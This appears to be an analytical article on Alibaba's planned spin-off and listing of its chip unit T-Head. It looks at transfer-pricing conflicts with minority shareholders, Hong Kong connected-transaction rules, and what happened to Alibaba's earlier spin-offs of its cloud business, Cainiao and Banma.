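Suppose T-Head sells Alibaba Cloud 200,000 chips a year and cuts the price of each by 5,000 yuan. T-Head's yearly profit falls by 1 billion yuan, and Alibaba Cloud's costs fall by the same amount over the life of the chips. With a stake of $s$ and a price cut worth $D$ in total, Alibaba's shareholders gain

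$$D - sD = (1 - s)D$$

before tax. At 90%, they gain 100 million yuan, and minority shareholders lose 100 million. If Alibaba later sold down to 55%, the same price cut would move 450 million yuan. The temptation to underpay therefore grows as Alibaba sells more of T-Head, and the later share sales that make a listing attractive to Alibaba would also make the conflict worse.

Before the IPO, Alibaba has the opposite incentive, to overpay for chips, because higher prices make T-Head look more valuable. At 22 times sales, overpaying by 1 billion yuan a year would add 2.2 billion yuan to the price of a 10% stake. Continuing to overpay after the IPO would cost Alibaba's shareholders only 100 million yuan a year, because they would still own 90% of T-Head. IPO buyers should worry at least as much about chip prices being too high as too low, since Alibaba could lower them after the sale.

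The main protection is Chapter 14A of the Hong Kong exchange's listing rules, which covers connected transactions. Anyone with at least 10% of the votes in a listed company is normally a connected person, so Alibaba and the companies it controls would qualify. Regular chip sales to them would need a written agreement with a yearly cap, usually lasting no more than three years. T-Head's independent directors and auditors would have to check the sales every year.

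Under the exchange's long-standing thresholds, shareholders must vote on a sales agreement with a parent company when the agreement's yearly cap reaches 5% of the listed company on any of the usual size tests. T-Head's sales to Alibaba would be far above that. An independent financial adviser would give an opinion on the terms, and Alibaba could not vote. If Alibaba owned 90% of T-Head and outsiders held the other 10%, investors with just over 5% of the company could block the agreement.

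That gives minority shareholders more power than their small stake suggests. But if the exchange waived the vote on a first three-year agreement, as it often does for new listings, they might not vote on chip prices until 2030. Even then, they would be reluctant to reject a deal with T-Head's largest customer.

A fair price is also hard to establish. Companies usually show that a connected deal is fair by comparing it with sales to outsiders, and T-Head has few of those. An outside telecom company that buys complete servers, with installation and a warranty, is paying for much more than the chips. T-Head could instead charge its costs plus a fixed margin, but someone would still have to choose the margin.

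The rules also control prices better than they control who gets the chips. Suppose Alibaba Cloud pays 45,000 yuan for a chip and makes 50,000 yuan in profit by renting it out, while an outside company would pay T-Head 60,000 yuan for the same chip. T-Head's minority shareholders would prefer the outside sale, which brings in 15,000 yuan more. Alibaba would get 90% of that extra, or 13,500 yuan, but would lose the 50,000 yuan from renting, so it will want the chip to go to Alibaba Cloud. Independent directors can object, and the yearly cap puts some limit on sales to Alibaba, but T-Head can turn down an outside order without asking shareholders.

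### What happened to Alibaba's earlier spin-offs?

| Business | Stake Alibaba planned to keep | What Alibaba did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | None | Announced a full spin-off in May 2023 and dropped it in November 2023 | US chip controls |
| Cainiao, logistics | More than 50% | Applied to list it in September 2023 and withdrew in March 2024 | Cainiao's strategic importance and a weak IPO market |
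| Banma, car software | More than 30%, down from 44.72% | Proposed a listing in August 2025 | A clearer value and separate access to capital |

Alibaba had planned to fully spin off its cloud business by distributing the shares to its own shareholders. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips in October 2023, and a month later Alibaba said a full spin-off might no longer "achieve the intended effect of shareholder value enhancement" (Fortune, 2023). At the same time, it put the IPO of its grocery chain, Freshippo, on hold.

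American controls made Alibaba's cloud business less valuable because it might not get enough chips, but they give Chinese companies a reason to buy T-Head's chips. They could still stop this listing if they cut off T-Head's access to manufacturing or memory. The cloud plan shows how quickly Alibaba can change its mind after a new rule. The latest US rule took effect on 19 November 2026, nine days after Alibaba announced the T-Head spin-off, and Wu was already talking about smaller investment plans that day.

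Cainiao is the more worrying precedent. As with T-Head, Alibaba planned to keep control of it (Alibaba, 2023), and the IPO was supposed to raise about $1 billion. When Alibaba withdrew the application, its chairman, Joseph Tsai, said that Cainiao was strategically important and that the IPO market was too weak to reflect its value. Alibaba then offered up to $3.75 billion, far more than the IPO was supposed to raise, to buy out the other shareholders and employees.

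Both of Tsai's reasons could apply to T-Head. It is at least as important to Alibaba's AI plans as Cainiao was to its shopping business, and the prices of comparable chip companies have fallen a long way. On 19 November, the Hang Seng Index, Hong Kong's main share index, also fell below 23,000 and Alibaba's shares reached a one-year low, according to 信報. Alibaba's low share price makes another placement less appealing, which is a reason to raise money through T-Head. But if investors also offer a low price for T-Head, Alibaba has enough cash to wait.

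Banma is a less useful comparison for T-Head. Alibaba did not own a majority of Banma even before the planned listing, according to FilingReader's *Alibaba proposes spin-off of Banma Network Technology* (2025). Alibaba would count Banma as an associated company and report only its share of Banma's profit or loss. Alibaba gave much the same reasons for listing Banma as for listing T-Head, which suggests that the reasons are partly standard language written to meet the exchange's test of commercial benefit.

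Two abandoned plans are too few to give a reliable success rate, and Alibaba made both during a 2023 reorganization that it largely reversed. T-Head has better prospects because demand for Chinese AI chips is strong and its engineers would benefit directly from a listing. The IPO is more likely than not to happen eventually, though it could easily slip beyond 2027. Abandoning this plan would also cost Alibaba less than abandoning Cainiao's did, because in November it still owned all of the listing applicant, so it would have no outside shareholders to buy out.
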